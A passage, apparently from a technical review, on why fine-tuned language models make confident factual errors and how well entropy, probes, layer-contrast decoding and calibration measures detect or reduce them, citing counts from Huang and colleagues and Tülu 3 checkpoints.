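| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper attributes most of the effect to changes in the model's weights, but its counts don't support this for two of the three models. When the prompt was just the bare question, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The comparison is also confounded, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none.

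Better evidence that training matters comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example replies, then to 621 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. It reached 852 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Answer length barely changed between stages, so it can't explain the rise.

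Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify the preference. Training therefore keeps pushing the gap wider, though more weakly as it grows. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a compatible theory, which predicts that a model trained to predict text will have calibrated confidence in the meaning of its answers if it can predict from a question how its answers would be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect the same after preference training or reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. It also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration.

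As a remedy, Huang and colleagues cap the gap that DPO rewards, and lower the cap when the original model was uncertain. After one pass through the training data, Mistral 7B made 2% fewer confident errors with the cap than without it (1,591 versus 1,630). After eight passes, it made 35% fewer (1,559 versus 2,409). The method therefore mainly prevents damage from prolonged training and doesn't remove the confident errors that the model starts with.

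### What gives a confident error away

When Huang and colleagues resampled Mistral's confident errors at a temperature of 0.7, the same wrong answer recurred about 68% of the time. Agreement between ten samples therefore barely distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 on Mistral and 0.52 on Qwen3 8B. The entropy of the final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, because correct answers tend to have slightly more concentrated distributions even above 95% confidence. In practice, this helps only a little. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% on Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% on Qwen.

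Right and wrong answers look much alike in the logit lens. In Mistral, the gap between the top two logits stayed close to zero for both until about 85% of the way through the network. It then grew to more than 4 within three layers, which makes the top token over 50 times as probable as the second. Huang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain no early sign of a confident error.

Their own probes contradict this. Linear classifiers trained on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, reached an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.81 at layer 31 of Mistral. The hidden states therefore contain information about these errors that the lens doesn't show. Some of that information may only indicate that the subject is obscure. 72% of Mistral's confident errors come from the PopQA dataset, compared with 50% of its confident correct answers. With those proportions, a classifier that only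 recognised the dataset would score about 0.61.

The hidden states behind some confident errors may resemble those behind correct recall. In one example from the study, a model names Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which John le Carré wrote. Fleming also wrote famous spy novels, so the model may have reached his name through real associations with the subject. In that case, a probe that detects whether the model recalled such associations would mark the answer as reliable. An invented answer about a subject that rarely appeared in the training data should be easier to catch, because the model has few associations to recall.

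Confident errors also differ in whether the correct answer ranks high among the model's alternatives. The median rank of the correct answer's first token on TriviaQA was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen, compared with 42 and 16 on PopQA. The model may therefore have learned the right answer in many TriviaQA cases but lack it in more PopQA cases. Even a highly ranked correct token can have little probability, however. On average, the correct token's logit was about 10 below that of the top-ranked wrong token, a gap that makes it more than 10,000 times less probable.

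### Contrasting layers on confident errors

DoLa's usual threshold keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. When the top token has more than 91% of the probability, no other token can pass, so DoLa returns that token whatever the earlier layers contain. It therefore can't correct most errors of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler contrast, with no such threshold in its formula, that subtracts a fixed fraction of one intermediate layer's logits from the final logits. They tried 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and accepted a setting only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers. They report percentages for eight of the settings, which the table converts into numbers of answers. The last layer is 32 in Mistral 7B and 36 in Qwen3 8B.

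| Model and layer | Scaling | Fraction subtracted | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 31 | Raw | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral, 31 | Normalised | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral, 30 | Normalised | 0.5 | 7 | 23 |
| Mistral, 20 | Normalised | 0.5 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen, 35 | Normalised | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen, 34 | Normalised | 0.5 | 8 | 89 |
| Qwen, 35 | Raw | 0.2 | 2 | 198 |
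| Qwen, 24 | Raw | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |

The best acceptable settings corrected 4 of the 200 errors. Contrasting with Mistral's layer 20 corrected 22 errors but lost 16 correct answers. One setting lost 198 correct answers, which suggests that the subtraction broke the output altogether. DoLa uses a threshold to prevent this. The experiment is therefore good evidence against plain subtraction, but not a full test of DoLa.

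The same study reports that layer contrasting reduces errors by at most about 8%, which overstates the benefit. Rerunning ordinary greedy decoding in the same test also removed some of the errors, presumably because of differences in the set-up. On Mistral, greedy decoding removed 3.7% and layer contrasting removed 6.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.2% and 3.4%.

### Ranking answers and stating a probability

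Most of the detectors in this field report an AUROC, which reflects their ranking of answers but not their calibration. An invented example with 1,000 answers shows how far the two can diverge:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 30% | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |

Pairing each of the 400 correct answers with each of the 600 wrong ones gives 240,000 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 163,200 pairs, and the two tie in 57,600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 192,000 / 240,000 = 0.80.

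The ranking is useful, since answers in the top group are seven times as likely to be correct as those in the bottom group, but the percentages are wrong by 20 points at every level. Someone who accepts all the answers marked 90% would expect 40 mistakes and get 120.

Relabelling the three groups as 70%, 40% and 10% makes the score perfectly calibrated on these answers and leaves the AUROC at 0.80. The new labels may be wrong for other questions. If harder questions halved the number of correct answers in each group and left the number of wrong ones unchanged, the AUROC would still be 0.80. But the top group would then have 140 correct and 120 wrong answers, so its accuracy would be 54% instead of 70%.

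Relabelling also doesn't separate the 120 wrong answers in the original top group from the 280 correct ones, because they all have the same score. Separating them would require another signal that differs between right and wrong answers.
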